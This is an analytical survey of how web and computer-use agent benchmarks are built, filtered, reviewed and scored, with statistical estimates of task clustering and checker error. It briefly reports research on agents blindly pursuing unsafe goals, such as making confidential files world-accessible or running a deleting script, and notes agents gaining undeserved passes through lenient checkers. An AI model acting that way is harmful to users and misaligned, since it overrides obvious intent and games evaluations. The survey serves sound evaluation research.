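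Ishmam and Marino say they avoided templates because templates tend to produce redundant tasks. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. Its experiments compare models, page designs and training methods on the same hand-written goals. Testing the claim would require generating tasks from templates for the same websites and comparing how closely the results agree within each group of related tasks.

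TimeWarp has 1,386 tasks (231 goals on each of six page designs). Of these, 768 are for training, which leaves 618 for testing, or 103 goals. The published success rates confirm the figure of 103 goals. The table shows the results for the best model, a trained version of Qwen-3 4B, on the sixth design, which is a minimal baseline and doesn't represent a period of the web's history. The model had three runs per goal. The numbers of test goals and solved runs were calculated from the percentages.

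| Part of TimeWarp | All goals | Test goals | Runs solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 70 | 31 | 29 of 93 | 31.2% |
| News | 47 | 22 | 31 of 66 | 47.0% |
| Shop | 64 | 27 | 25 of 81 | 30.9% |
| Several sites | 50 | 23 | 34 of 69 | 49.3% |
| Total | 231 | 103 | 119 of 309 | 38.5% |

Over all six designs, the same model averaged 37.7%. With 103 independent results, the standard error would be

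√(0.377 × 0.623 / 103) = 0.048,

or 4.8 percentage points, and the 95% margin would be about 9.4 points either way. This is an upper limit, because the average covers 18 attempts at each goal (six designs, three runs each) and their results often differ. If all 1,854 attempts were unrelated, the standard error would be only 1.1 points. The true value lies between the two.

The paper's main result holds even at the upper limit of the standard error. Training raised the model's success rate from 20.4% to 37.7%. This gain of 17.3 points is about 2.8 standard errors if each score is based on 103 results. Smaller differences are less certain. The published standard errors seem to treat the three runs of each goal as independent. For the encyclopedia goals on the sixth design, the paper gives an error of 5 points, which is consistent with 93 separate results. If the three runs of each goal always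 agreed, the error would be 8.3 points.

### From 90 tasks to 870

A workplace task can need documents, colleagues to consult and a program to check the work, as well as a goal, which may take a few minutes to write. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *The Agent Company*, built a simulated software company with its own file storage, chat system and project management site. Language models play the agent's colleagues. The benchmark, TheAgentCompany, has 175 tasks, which took 20 people about 3,000 hours over more than two months, or about 17 hours per task including work shared between tasks. Some of the more complex tasks took over ten hours each to design, build and test.

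By comparison, Miyai and colleagues spent at least 34 minutes per task on WebChoreArena, which they built by filling in templates and reusing WebArena's websites. The two benchmarks differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the extra time that hand-writing takes. Much of the time spent on TheAgentCompany went into files and programs. A template-based version would also have needed these, but could have shared them between more tasks.

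Xu and colleagues also tried to choose their tasks less arbitrarily. They criticise earlier benchmarks for basing tasks on the habits of computer science researchers. They started instead from O*NET, a US government database of occupations and the tasks in each, and looked for jobs with many workers and high pay. They then chose tasks by consulting the database, drawing on their own work experience and brainstorming with language models. They warn that the benchmark doesn't cover any occupation completely, and that most of its tasks are fairly simple because a program has to be able to score them.

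Hand-written benchmarks can also be large. *WebDS* (Hsu, Yam et al., 2026) has 870 hand-written tasks on 29 websites, more tasks than WebArena produced from 241 templates. The agent has to find data on the web, analyse it, and sometimes act on the result, for example by posting it to a forum. The team interviewed eight specialists, including journalists and data scientists, about their work, then chose the websites from 100 candidates. Eight of the paper's authors wrote an average of 109 tasks each, and a second person reviewed every task.

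One likely reason Hsu and colleagues could write so many tasks is that most of the websites already existed and a language model does the scoring, so a new task needs little new software. Many of the tasks are also simple. The paper lists 344 as questions that need only one data source, such as "What is the lowest AAPL stock price from 2000–2020?" (AAPL is Apple's stock symbol.) Replacing the company and dates with blanks would turn that question into a template. Some of the paper's examples of harder tasks already contain blanks such as "[start date]", probably as shorthand. WebDS shows that a team can write hundreds of goals without templates, but it doesn't show that all 870 of its goals are different problems.

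### Keeping only the tasks that produce a failure

Task writers usually discard some drafts, and how they choose which to keep affects agents' scores. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) study what they call blind goal-directedness, an agent's tendency to pursue a goal even when it is unsafe, impossible or makes no sense in context. Their benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 tasks, 30 for each of three patterns: ignoring harmful context, guessing when an instruction is ambiguous, and pursuing contradictory or impossible goals. In one task, the user asks the agent to protect confidential files by changing their permissions to a setting that gives everyone full access.

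The authors wrote every task themselves. They describe each one as "independent and distinct" and say that none is a trivial rewording of another. They tried their drafts on several agents and models and dropped any that didn't reliably produce the behaviour or that seemed uninteresting. On the 90 tasks that remained, nine models showed the behaviour in an average of 80.8% of cases.

Such filtering raises the reported rate without any change in the agents. Suppose half of a team's drafts produce a certain behaviour 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, so the average is 50%. The team runs each draft twice and keeps it only if the behaviour appears both times. It keeps 64% of the first half (0.8 × 0.8) but only 4% of the second (0.2 × 0.2). In new runs, the remaining tasks produce the behaviour 76% of the time.

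The 80.8% figure therefore doesn't measure how often agents behave this way in ordinary use, or even how often they would on the first drafts of the tasks. Shayegani and colleagues don't report how many drafts they discarded, so readers can't correct for the filtering. The paper's statement that the behaviour is "highly prevalent" in leading agents is supported only for these 90 tasks.

Filtering can also distort comparisons. Keeping tasks because a particular model failed them puts that model at a disadvantage against models that were not used in the trials. The paper's test of safer prompts could have a similar problem. In that test, an instruction to pause and reflect before each step reduced the average rate from 80.8% to 61.4%. If the trials used the ordinary prompt, the team selected tasks on which that prompt does badly, so almost any other prompt would look somewhat better.

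Still, filtering makes sense for studying a failure or testing a remedy, because tasks that never produce the failure use up time and money. The differences between models in BLIND-ACT are also too large to dismiss. With the reflective prompt, the rate for Claude Opus 4 fell from 63.3% to 21.1%, while the rate for Qwen2.5-7B rose slightly.

Builders can also select for tasks that agents can already solve. Gan and colleagues kept only WebArena tasks that a strong earlier agent had solved, which removes impossible tasks but also many hard ones. Success rates on their set should therefore be higher than on WebArena as a whole. Builders could help readers judge the effect of either kind of filter by publishing the number of drafts, the rule for keeping them and the models used in the trials. Running the final models on a random sample of the discarded drafts would be better still.

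### Whether separate goals give unrelated results

An agent can fail two tasks for the same reason even when their wording has nothing in common. In TheAgentCompany, the file storage site opens with a pop-up window. Xu and colleagues tested an agent that read pages as text. It often couldn't close the window, which hindered it on many of the tasks that used the site. Although Xu and colleagues wrote those tasks separately, this agent had to close the same window at the start of each. Another agent, which worked from images of the pages, had less trouble with the window.

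Tasks on different websites can also be redundant if they require the same skill. For *WebSP-Eval*, Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues wrote tasks, such as switching off marketing cookies, that involve privacy and security settings on 28 sites. Many of these tasks mainly require reading and setting an on-off switch, and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed half of the tasks that involved one. A benchmark with dozens of such tasks measures this skill dozens of times.

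WebDS is large enough for a rough estimate of how much this clustering matters. Hsu and colleagues report success rates for ten subject areas, each with its own group of websites. The table shows four of these areas and three agents: AgentOccam and two versions of Browser Use with different models.

| Subject area | AgentOccam | Browser Use, Qwen2.5 | Browser Use, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and climate | 20.7% | 27.6% | 34.5% |
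| Economics and markets | 8.0% | 21.8% | 20.8% |
| Demographics and policy | 2.8% | 10.5% | 8.2% |
| Music | 1.0% | 8.7% | 6.7% |
| All tasks | 4.8% | 13.2% | 12.9% |

All three agents did best on energy and climate, and much worse on demographics and music. Since the same areas were easy for different agents, the differences are unlikely to be mainly due to chance. Only about 3% of the tasks concern energy and climate, but they account for about a seventh of AgentOccam's successes.

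The percentages also show roughly how many tasks each area has. With these counts, Miller's formula for clustered tasks gives a standard error of about 2.1 points for Browser Use with GPT-4o and 1.7 with Qwen2.5, compared with 1.1 from the ordinary formula. A score on the 870 tasks is therefore about as precise as one on 250 to 400 unrelated tasks. This calculation isn't in the paper, and it is imprecise because there are only ten areas of very unequal size. The standard errors it gives are more likely to be too small than too large. As with templates, the correction matters only for claims that go beyond the areas in the benchmark.

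The intraclass correlation behind this loss is only about 0.02 or 0.03 within a subject area, compared with a rough estimate of 0.36 for WorkBench's templates. Two hand-written tasks from the same area are therefore much less alike than two instances of the same template. The correlation still has a noticeable effect on the score because the areas are large, averaging around 87 tasks each. Some pairs within an area, such as two questions about stock prices, may be much more alike than the average pair.

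These results partly support the builders who prefer separate goals. Writing tasks by hand seems to remove most of the close similarity between them, but leaves a weaker similarity across large groups of tasks. Because the comparison is between one benchmark's subject areas and another's templates, with different agents and types of work, it can't show how much of the difference comes from how the tasks were written.

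An author's habits may also make tasks similar. The best-known evidence predates current agents. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three sets of language questions in which a few crowd workers had written most of the examples. Models did better when given an ID for each example's writer, and they could learn to recognise the most productive writers. They often did worse on examples by writers who were not in the training data. Geva and colleagues recommended that different people write the training and test examples.

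Their models trained on thousands of examples, whereas most agents attempt a benchmark without training on it, so the effect may be much weaker for agents. The risk is greater when researchers train an agent on goals written by the same team that wrote the test goals. TimeWarp draws its training and test goals from the same categories and adjusts the two sets to have similar mixes of tasks. This makes the test fair to the training method, but it means the 17-point gain measures improvement on new goals of familiar kinds, on familiar websites. Testing on goals written by an unconnected group would show how much of the gain carries over.

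Testers could measure the effect of authorship without any new tasks if a benchmark recorded an anonymous code for each task's author, as WebArena records each task's template. They could then treat each author's tasks as a cluster. With only eight authors, as in WebDS, the estimate would be rough, but it would show whether one person's tasks were unusually easy.

### What separate writing gains and what it costs

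The strongest reason to write tasks by hand is that a writer can combine conditions that would rarely fit into a template's slots. One BLIND-ACT task asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder. The folder contains two scripts, and one of them deletes everything. Somebody had to design that trap and the files that make the wrong choice tempting. Renaming the folder would add almost no variety, and designing a second trap of the same kind would take nearly as much thought as the first.

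Each attempt also provides more information when every task has a separate goal, which matters when attempts are expensive. In TheAgentCompany, Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about $4.20 per task, or about $735 for all 175 tasks. If the same 175 attempts were spent on templates with ten instances each, and the results were as closely related as in WorkBench, the design effect would reduce them to the equivalent of about 41 unrelated tasks. Separate goals would test the agent on far more kinds of problem for the same money.

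Careful writing produces few tasks, which makes scores less precise. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 30.3% of TheAgentCompany's tasks and the next-best model solved 26.3%, a difference of only seven tasks. The standard error of Gemini's score is about 3.5 points even if the tasks are unrelated, so the overall scores can't show which model is better, though a task-by-task comparison might.

A hand-written benchmark is also hard to replace once its tasks become public. A builder can change a template's values in an afternoon, although an agent may still remember the procedure. If TheAgentCompany's tasks leaked into training data, a new set could reuse the simulated company but would need new goals, files and checkers. Hsu and colleagues prepared for this by withholding 400 of WebDS's tasks from the public release. Official tests use changing selections from these 400. The team publishes each selection's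 goals and scores the answers others submit. This keeps the reference answers private, but each round makes more of the goals public, and someone will have to write replacements.

One task per goal also isn't enough to measure how dependable an agent is, but builders who write goals by hand can still create variants of them. TimeWarp varies the page design, and Ramesh and colleagues vary the starting state. Their 200 test cases include 138 distinct tasks, and the other 62 cases repeat a task from a different starting state. For example, a user might ask the agent to switch off email notifications when they are on, and again when they are already off, in which case the agent should check the setting and leave it alone.

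Such a pair can be more informative than two unrelated goals. An agent that always clicks the switch will pass the first case and fail the second. Ramesh and colleagues found that models have a strong tendency to act even when the setting is already correct. With only one case, that agent would appear either fully competent or incompetent at the task, depending on the starting state the author chose. The second case keeps the same goal and changes only the switch's starting position.

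## How tasks are checked before release

A carefully written goal can still be impossible to achieve, and a well-made template is no use if its checker tests for the wrong thing. Most benchmark builders therefore have someone review the tasks before release. The faults that remain after review depend largely on who the reviewers are and whether they complete the tasks or only read them.

### What can be wrong with a task

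A task's goal may be ambiguous. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asks the agent to sort some records but doesn't specify the order. The checker accepts only one order, so an agent that sorts the records in another sensible way fails.

A task's goal may be impossible. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe an OSWorld task about the computer's battery percentage. No agent can find the answer, because the task runs on a virtual machine with no battery information. WebArena's deliberately impossible tasks don't have this fault, because their checkers expect "N/A".

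A task's reference answer may be wrong. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis, that tells the agent to use a file called "ecg_1000hz.csv". The reference solution reads a different file, so the output of an agent that follows the instruction is compared with results from other data.

The checker may reject valid solutions. In another ScienceAgentBench task, the agent must write drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the checker searches for drug names such as "Foscarnet". A checker can also wrongly reject a single answer. Dong and colleagues found that WebArena failed an agent that had correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum.

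Finally, the checker may pass an agent that failed the task. τ-bench tests agents that serve airline customers, and some of its requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that returned nothing passed these tasks and scored 38% on the airline tasks overall, more than an agent based on GPT-4o.

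Lenient checkers raise scores, while most of the other faults lower them. A wrong reference answer can do either, because agents that answer correctly fail and agents that make the same mistake as the task's author pass.

### Why authors overlook their own faults

Authors know what a goal is supposed to mean, so they have trouble noticing what the wording leaves out. Tu and colleagues relate this to two findings from psychology and economics. The "curse of knowledge" is the difficulty of imagining not knowing something one knows, and "solution fixation" is the tendency to stay attached to one's first solution.

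One example comes from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. The goal is to find all genes whose activity differs significantly between groups, but the reference program first removes two samples that the goal never mentions. The task's author probably had a good scientific reason, but an agent that isn't told to remove the samples may analyse all the data and get a different answer. All five language models that reviewed the task identified the problem, but the human experts who had revised the benchmark had missed it.

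A second reader may therefore not be enough. ScienceAgentBench's creators and nine subject experts reviewed its tasks in several rounds and still missed both the wrong file and the drug names. Someone who reads the goal next to the author's solution can easily adopt the author's assumptions. A reviewer who receives only what the agent will receive has to make any choices the task leaves unspecified, and is therefore more likely to notice the gaps.

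### Completing the task a second time

Two people annotated each of WebArena's information questions, and a third settled disagreements. Most annotators were authors of the paper, but one came from outside the team. If two annotators each made mistakes on 5% of the questions, independently of each other, both would be wrong on only 0.25%. In practice the rate may be higher, because both may make the same mistake, such as overlooking orders on a second page.

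This procedure is good at finding wrong answers and impossible goals. It can also reveal an ambiguous goal, because two people who read it differently will often give different answers. But having a third person pick one of those answers doesn't make the goal clearer to the agent, so the team would also have to reword it.

Agreement on the answer doesn't test the checker either. Zhou and colleagues use GPT-4 to judge answers in 82 tasks, and they compared 40 of its judgements with their own. The judgements matched in 39 cases, which is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 87% to nearly 100%.

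Tasks that change a website had less independent checking, although the team often discussed difficult ones together. Whoever prepared a task's checking program had to carry out the whole task, which should reveal an impossible goal. Doing so wouldn't necessarily reveal that the program rejects another valid solution, such as a post that spells out "New York City".

Chen, Yuen and colleagues (2024) used a similar form of peer review for *SPA-Bench*, a benchmark of smartphone tasks. Annotators recorded a solution to every task and cross-checked one another's goals, solutions and success criteria. They also tried the tasks on different devices and app versions, and repeated the checks before running experiments. This can catch tasks that app updates have broken since they were written.

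In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, two people independently complete each task from start to finish and check that the scoring criteria match the goal. Several leading agents then attempt the task, and the builders examine their runs for unexpected solutions.

The builders look separately for results that the checker wrongly accepts and results that it wrongly rejects. For example, if the goal is to find the shortest walking route, a checker that tests only the stops would also accept a driving route. A rigid checker might reject a correct result because of harmless formatting. When there are too many valid results for a checker to cover, the builders make the instruction more specific or remove the task.

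Completing tasks again to check them can take a lot of time. The students who attempted WebArena's tasks averaged 110 seconds per task, so repeating all 812 would take about 25 hours. The median task in *OSWorld 2.0* takes a person about 1.6 hours. At that pace, two people who each completed all 108 tasks would need about 350 hours in total.

### Letting agents try the task

Kerboua and colleagues use a language-model agent as the first reviewer of tasks in WebArena-Pro. One of the paper's authors writes a goal and drafts the scoring criteria, and the agent then attempts the task. If it succeeds at the first attempt, the team discards the task as trivial. This should also remove some tasks with lenient checkers, since an agent can pass those without completing the task.

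A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the task may be difficult, impossible or wrongly scored. The filter keeps all three kinds, so it can increase the share of faulty tasks. Suppose 10 of 100 drafts are so broken that no agent can pass them, and the agent solves 40% of the other 90. The team discards 36 sound tasks and keeps 64 drafts, including the 10 broken ones, so the share of broken tasks rises from 10% to about 16%.

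A second annotator then opens the live site, checks that the task is feasible, settles the final criteria and confirms the difficulty label. They should find most impossible goals and missing pages. But they belong to the same team as the task's author and start from the author's draft criteria, so they can easily overlook a valid solution that the author didn't consider. TimeWarp's team used external checkers, who are less likely to share the task writers' assumptions.

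Simpler automatic tests can find some faults with little effort. Running an agent that does nothing would have exposed the problem in τ-bench before release. Zhu and colleagues recommend writing an automatic solver that carries out a known solution to each task. If the checker rejects that solution, either the solution or the checker is wrong. A solver written by the task's author can still repeat the author's mistakes, such as reading the wrong data file.

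They also recommend checking trial runs for odd results. If every agent fails an apparently easy task, the task may be impossible. If agents succeed only on hard tasks, they may have found a shortcut.

### Reading the task without completing it

*AgencyBench* has 138 tasks, many of which involve building software in stages. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) had 20 experts write the tasks, the scoring criteria and the evaluation scripts. A separate panel of four then reviewed every task, and any task without unanimous approval was revised and reviewed again.

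When all four reviewers must approve a task, a single objection is enough to reject it. If each reviewer has an independent 50% chance of noticing a fault, the panel will catch 94% of faults, compared with 69% if rejection took two objections. Extra reviewers help less when they have similar backgrounds and overlook the same things.

The panel checked the task descriptions, difficulty and environment setup, so it was well placed to notice unclear goals and missing files. Li and colleagues don't mention the panel completing the tasks or testing the evaluation scripts, so a plausible but wrong reference solution or script could have passed.

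The language-model judge was compared with human experts on 50 tasks. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.93, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that the judge applies the criteria much as the experts do. But because both used the same criteria, they could agree closely even when a criterion requires the wrong thing.

*STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automates both the writing and the first review of tasks. One agent creates a task, and another checks it without solving or changing it. The reviewing agent confirms that all the parts are present, that the scoring is objective and that the task is difficult enough. It also builds the environment twice from a clean state and compares the two copies, including files, emails and calendar entries. This comparison is a good way to find a setup that changes from run to run, which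 a person might easily miss.

The automatic reviewer assesses each task in four areas and adds the results into a score out of 100. A task needs more than 80 to pass, so one with a serious fault in one area can still pass if it does well enough in the other three. The reviewer also doesn't test whether someone can reach the reference result from the instruction.

Three hired annotators then reviewed the 46 tasks that had passed, and six (13%) did not enter the final benchmark. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for that rate is wide, from about 6% to 26%. The human review was still useful after an average of 2.67 rounds of automatic repair per task.

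Several models can find more faults than one. Independent experts had revised 17 of 50 BIXBench tasks, and Tu and colleagues divided those revisions into 24 separate problems. The best of five models exactly identified 13 of the problems, and the five together identified 20. Given their individual results, the five would have found about 23 if each model's misses had been independent of the others', so there was some overlap in what they missed.

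The whole review cost less than 15 dollars and produced 383 findings. Many were repeats or concerned things the experts had not changed, so somebody still has to decide which findings are real faults. Tu and colleagues took less than an hour to go through the findings that didn't match the experts' revisions.

### How checker errors change a score

Suppose that an agent truly solves a share p of the tasks. The checker passes a share a of its real successes and a share b of its failures. The observed success rate is then

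observed rate = p·a + (1 − p)·b.

If p = 0.60, a = 0.90 and b = 0.05, the observed rate is 0.54 + 0.02 = 0.56. The checker wrongly fails 6% of all tasks and wrongly passes 2%, so the errors partly cancel out.

With the same checker, an agent with a true success rate of 10% would score 13.5%, and one with 90% would score 81.5%. The checker's errors raise the scores of weak agents and lower those of strong ones. A perfect agent would score 90%.

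If a and b are the same for two agents with true rates p₁ and p₂, the difference between their observed rates is

(p₁ − p₂) × (a − b).

In this example, a − b is 0.85, so a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 8.5. The better agent still scores higher on average, but the gap is harder to distinguish from chance. A builder would need about 38% more tasks to detect it as reliably, since 1/0.85² is about 1.38.

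Impossible tasks lower p itself, because no agent can solve them, and improving the checker won't raise it. If 5% of the tasks are impossible, no agent can truly solve more than 95%.

A builder can estimate a by giving the checker results known to be correct, and b by giving it results known to be wrong. *OSWorld 2.0* tests its language-model judges this way, using wrong results that are easy to confuse with correct ones. An estimate of b based only on obvious failures would probably be too low.

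Changing a checker to accept more valid solutions can also make it accept more failures. When a criterion has no single clear-cut result, WebArena-Pro applies up to three graders in turn, ending with a language-model judge, and the criterion passes as soon as one grader accepts it. If two graders each accepted 90% of real successes and 5% of failures, and their errors were independent, the two used in turn would accept 99% of successes but also almost 10% of failures.

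More seriously, a and b may differ between agents. Kerboua and colleagues compared the WebArena-Pro judge with people on runs by six models. The judge agreed with people on 96.9% of the criteria for Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs, but on only 83.1% for Gemma4 31B's and Qwen 3.6 27B's. With about 130 criteria per model, the difference is probably too large to be chance. These figures can't be used to correct the benchmark's scores, because they don't separate wrongly passed criteria from wrongly failed ones and they leave out the graders that come before the judge.

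Even a moderate difference in how often a checker wrongly fails each agent could create a false ranking. For example, suppose two agents each solve 60% of the tasks. If the checker rejects every failure but accepts only 95% of the first agent's successes and 80% of the second's, perhaps because the second phrases its answers unusually, the agents will score 57% and 48%. Adding more tasks would make this false gap look more certain.

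### Faults shared by a template's instances

Templates make faults easier to spread, but also easier to repair. If the function behind AdvSim2Real's task about packs rounded to the nearest whole number instead of rounding up, it could give wrong answers across the template's instances. A reviewer who noticed this could fix every instance by changing one line.

Suppose that each separately written task has a 10% chance of being faulty. In a benchmark of 240 such tasks, the expected number of faulty ones is 24, and the standard deviation of the faulty share is

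√(0.10 × 0.90 / 240) = 0.019,

or 1.9 percentage points. Now suppose that the 240 tasks come from 60 templates with four instances each, and that a fault in a template spoils all four. The expected number is still 24, but there are only 60 independent chances of a fault, so the standard deviation is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 60) = 0.039,

or 3.9 points. The chance that at least 15% of the benchmark is faulty rises from about 1% to 14%.

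This calculation ignores the fact that templates are quicker to review. One person reviewing 240 separate tasks takes as much total time as four people each reviewing all 60 templates. If each reviewer independently finds half of the faults, about 5% of the separate tasks will remain faulty, compared with 0.6% of the templates. Reviewers who share blind spots would miss more of the faults in the templates, but the templates could still end up with fewer faults.

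However, reviewing only the template misses faults caused by particular slot values. A goal that asks for the customer with a certain phone number may be clear in the template but ambiguous once it is filled in with a number that two customers share. Checking one instance may not be enough either. With the rounding mistake, an order of 58 units in packs of 12 would give the correct answer of 5 packs, but an order of 50 units would give 4 instead of 5.

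A program can check every instance for some of these faults, for example by flagging any phone number that doesn't match exactly one customer. A person can then complete several instances of each template, choosing values likely to cause trouble, such as an order for slightly more than a whole number of packs.

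## What audits found and how scores moved

The team behind the desktop benchmark OSWorld spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before its release in April 2024. Over the next 15 months, outside organisations still reported about 300 problems, according to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). Many faults become apparent only when capable agents attempt the tasks and someone investigates the failures. An audit's results depend on whether the auditors reread the tasks, repair the checkers or judge agents' runs by hand.

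### WebArena Verified

The most thorough revision of WebArena is *WebArena Verified*, which the software company ServiceNow released in 2025. Its team reviewed all 812 tasks, reference answers and checkers by hand and clarified ambiguous instructions. Two of WebArena's original authors, Shuyan Zhou and Graham Neubig, gave the team guidance.

The biggest change is in how the checkers compare answers. Many of the original checkers search the agent's reply for a piece of text. In the new version, the agent returns its answer in separate fields, and the checker converts each value to a standard form before comparing it. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* gives the example of a task that asks for the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. When the agent answers with "Jan", "Feb" and "March", the checker converts these to full month names and accepts them.

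In a similar WebArena task, probably from the same template, the goal asked for each month in the form MM:COUNT, but the reference answer was originally "January: 11 orders, February: 16 orders". Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *VisualAgentBench*, changed the answer to "01:11, 02:16" for their version of WebArena.

The new checkers are stricter in other ways. Some of the original ones passed an agent that opened the right page but never reported the information the user wanted. The new ones would fail that agent, because they also require agents to state whether they retrieved information, changed something or only navigated. An agent that found the right answer but chose the wrong one of these three labels would also fail, although ServiceNow argues that current models rarely have trouble with the required format.

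On the one baseline agent tested, the new version of WebArena "reduces false negatives by approximately 11%", where a false negative is a successful run that the checker fails. Read literally, this is a relative reduction, but it may mean percentage points, and which is intended is unclear from the abstract. If the old checkers wrongly failed 50 of the 812 runs, a relative reduction of 11% would recover five or six of them, adding about 0.7 points to the success rate. Eleven percentage points of all 812 tasks would be 89 runs. On either reading, it would be wrong to add 11 points to old WebArena scores, because the figure comes from a single agent and doesn't count runs that used to pass and now fail.

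The new version's checkers use only the agent's answer and a log of the browser's network traffic, so anyone with these records can rescore a run after a checker changes. This gives a better measurement of the checker's effect, because the agent's behaviour is the same for both scores and any difference comes from the checker.

### Two versions of the hard subset

*WebArena Verified* also offers a smaller set of difficult tasks. The paper's abstract describes a set of 137 tasks that reduces the cost of a test by 83%, but the released set has 258, a reduction of about 68%.

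ServiceNow's *Hard Subset* explains how the team chose the 258 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty from the runs of eight agents, then took up to three tasks from each category on each website, or two if the category was easy. They kept all 48 tasks that span several websites. They dropped every task that uses only the map site, because they had found contamination there.

ServiceNow doesn't explain why the number of tasks in the hard subset rose from 137 to 258. It may have wanted broader coverage, which the selection rule aims for along with difficulty, but this is a guess. Because the subset changed, anyone publishing a score on it should state which version they used. The name "hard" is slightly misleading, since just over half of the 258 tasks have a predicted success rate above 20%.

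### Other repairs to WebArena

ServiceNow removed language-model judges to make scoring predictable. *Surfer 2* (2025), which describes a computer-use agent, instead replaced text matching with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges. The agent's developers also corrected 71 tasks with wrong labels. For *cotomi Act* (2026), another agent, three annotators checked every automatic judgement on 179 WebArena tasks because they had found both false passes and false failures.

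These repairs are sensible, but each produces a slightly different benchmark under the same name. Both agents' developers also corrected the test on which they reported their own scores. Even if they were scrupulous, their results aren't directly comparable with scores from the original checkers.

Liu and colleagues' version, WebArena-Lite, has become a separate benchmark with 165 tasks, each from a different template and confined to one website. Liu and colleagues give the number of corrected tasks as 39 in one passage and 30 in another, and their list of corrections has 38 entries. By a count of that list, 22 entries change only the method of comparison, 13 change the reference answer, and three add a page address to check.

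One of the 22 is the question about the customer with the most cancellations. The new checker accepts any answer that contains "Samantha Jones". An agent that replies in a full sentence now passes, but so would one that lists several customers, including Samantha Jones. Other entries correct mistakes. For example, to pass a task that asked how many commits two people made to a project on a certain day, an agent had to answer 1, but the correct number was 0.

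### Human review of WebArena-Lite runs

Even after these corrections, the checkers rejected successful runs. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on all 165 tasks in four settings. In all four, the agent had a memory aid that summarised its progress after each action. In two, it also had written guides to the websites. The agent could take at most 15 or 25 actions, depending on the setting.

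The automatic checker scored each run first. Reviewers then examined every failed run, using the state of the website, screenshots and the agent's answer. They changed a failure to a success only if this evidence showed that the agent had met the requirements.

| Setting | Passed by the checker | Accepted after review | Added by review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 actions, no guides | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) | 9 |
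| 15 actions, guides | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) | 12 |
| 25 actions, no guides | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) | 14 |
| 25 actions, guides | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) | 12 |

The review raised the scores by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points, which means the checker had missed 16% to 25% of the successes the reviewers accepted.

The review also changed the comparisons between settings. Before it, the guides made no difference when the agent was allowed 15 actions and added eight solved tasks when it was allowed 25. After the review, they added three solved tasks with 15 actions and six with 25, and neither gain is statistically significant (p = 0.55 and 0.39). Without guides, the agent had seemed to solve six fewer tasks with 25 actions than with 15, but after the review the difference was only one.

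Gan and colleagues reviewed only the failed runs, so their corrections could only raise the scores. A checker can also pass runs that should fail, as Zhu and colleagues found with τ-bench. If WebArena-Lite's checkers wrongly passed a few of GPT-5.5's runs, the corrected scores are too high.

Some of the corrections are also debatable, such as those for runs in which the agent reached a valid result but then ended with an action the system couldn't accept. One reviewer might blame the checker, while another might count the run as a failure because the agent didn't deliver its answer. The reviewers used a tool that shows all the settings for a task on one page, so they may have known which runs had the guides.

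Corrections of this size matter when researchers claim an improvement. *WebATLAS* (Cheng, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that its agent solved 63% of WebArena-Lite, against 53.9% for the best earlier system. That gap is about 15 tasks, and the checker missed 14 successes in one of GPT-5.5's settings. The new agent would still be ahead if the checker missed similar shares of both agents' successes, but little of the gap might remain if it missed mostly the older agent's.

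The improvement could also be due to chance. With 165 tasks and two separately measured scores, its standard error is about 5.4 points, so the improvement is only 1.7 standard errors from zero.

### How often rule-based checkers reject good work

For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts judge 1,302 runs by agents based on four models. The tasks came from five web benchmarks, including WebArena and WorkArena. Unlike Gan and colleagues, Lù and colleagues included runs that the official checkers had passed as well as runs the checkers had failed.

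The official checkers passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts judged successful, and the experts agreed with 83.8% of the checkers' passes. So for every 100 runs the experts judged successful, the checkers would pass about 56, plus another 11 or so that the experts rejected. That makes about 67 passes, so the official score is about two thirds of the experts' score.

Many of the rejected answers differed from the reference in trivial ways. In one WebArena task, the agent must name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that replied "The closest national park to Portland [...] is Acadia National Park" failed because the checker accepted only the name of the park.

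The errors also affected some agents much more than others. The table gives success rates on WebArena, including those from a GPT-4o judge that saw the final page's text structure.

| Model | Experts | Official checkers | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

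Qwen ranked above GPT-4o when the official checkers scored the answers, but below it when experts did. This may be because GPT-4o and Claude more often put correct answers in full sentences, which strict checkers reject.

The reversal is uncertain because each model's percentage is based on only about 78 tasks. The experts gave GPT-4o seven more successes than Qwen. When a second expert judged GPT-4o's WebArena runs, the two experts agreed 89.3% of the time, which would amount to about eight disagreements in 78 runs. The overall underestimate is much harder to explain this way, because it appears for every model in the table.

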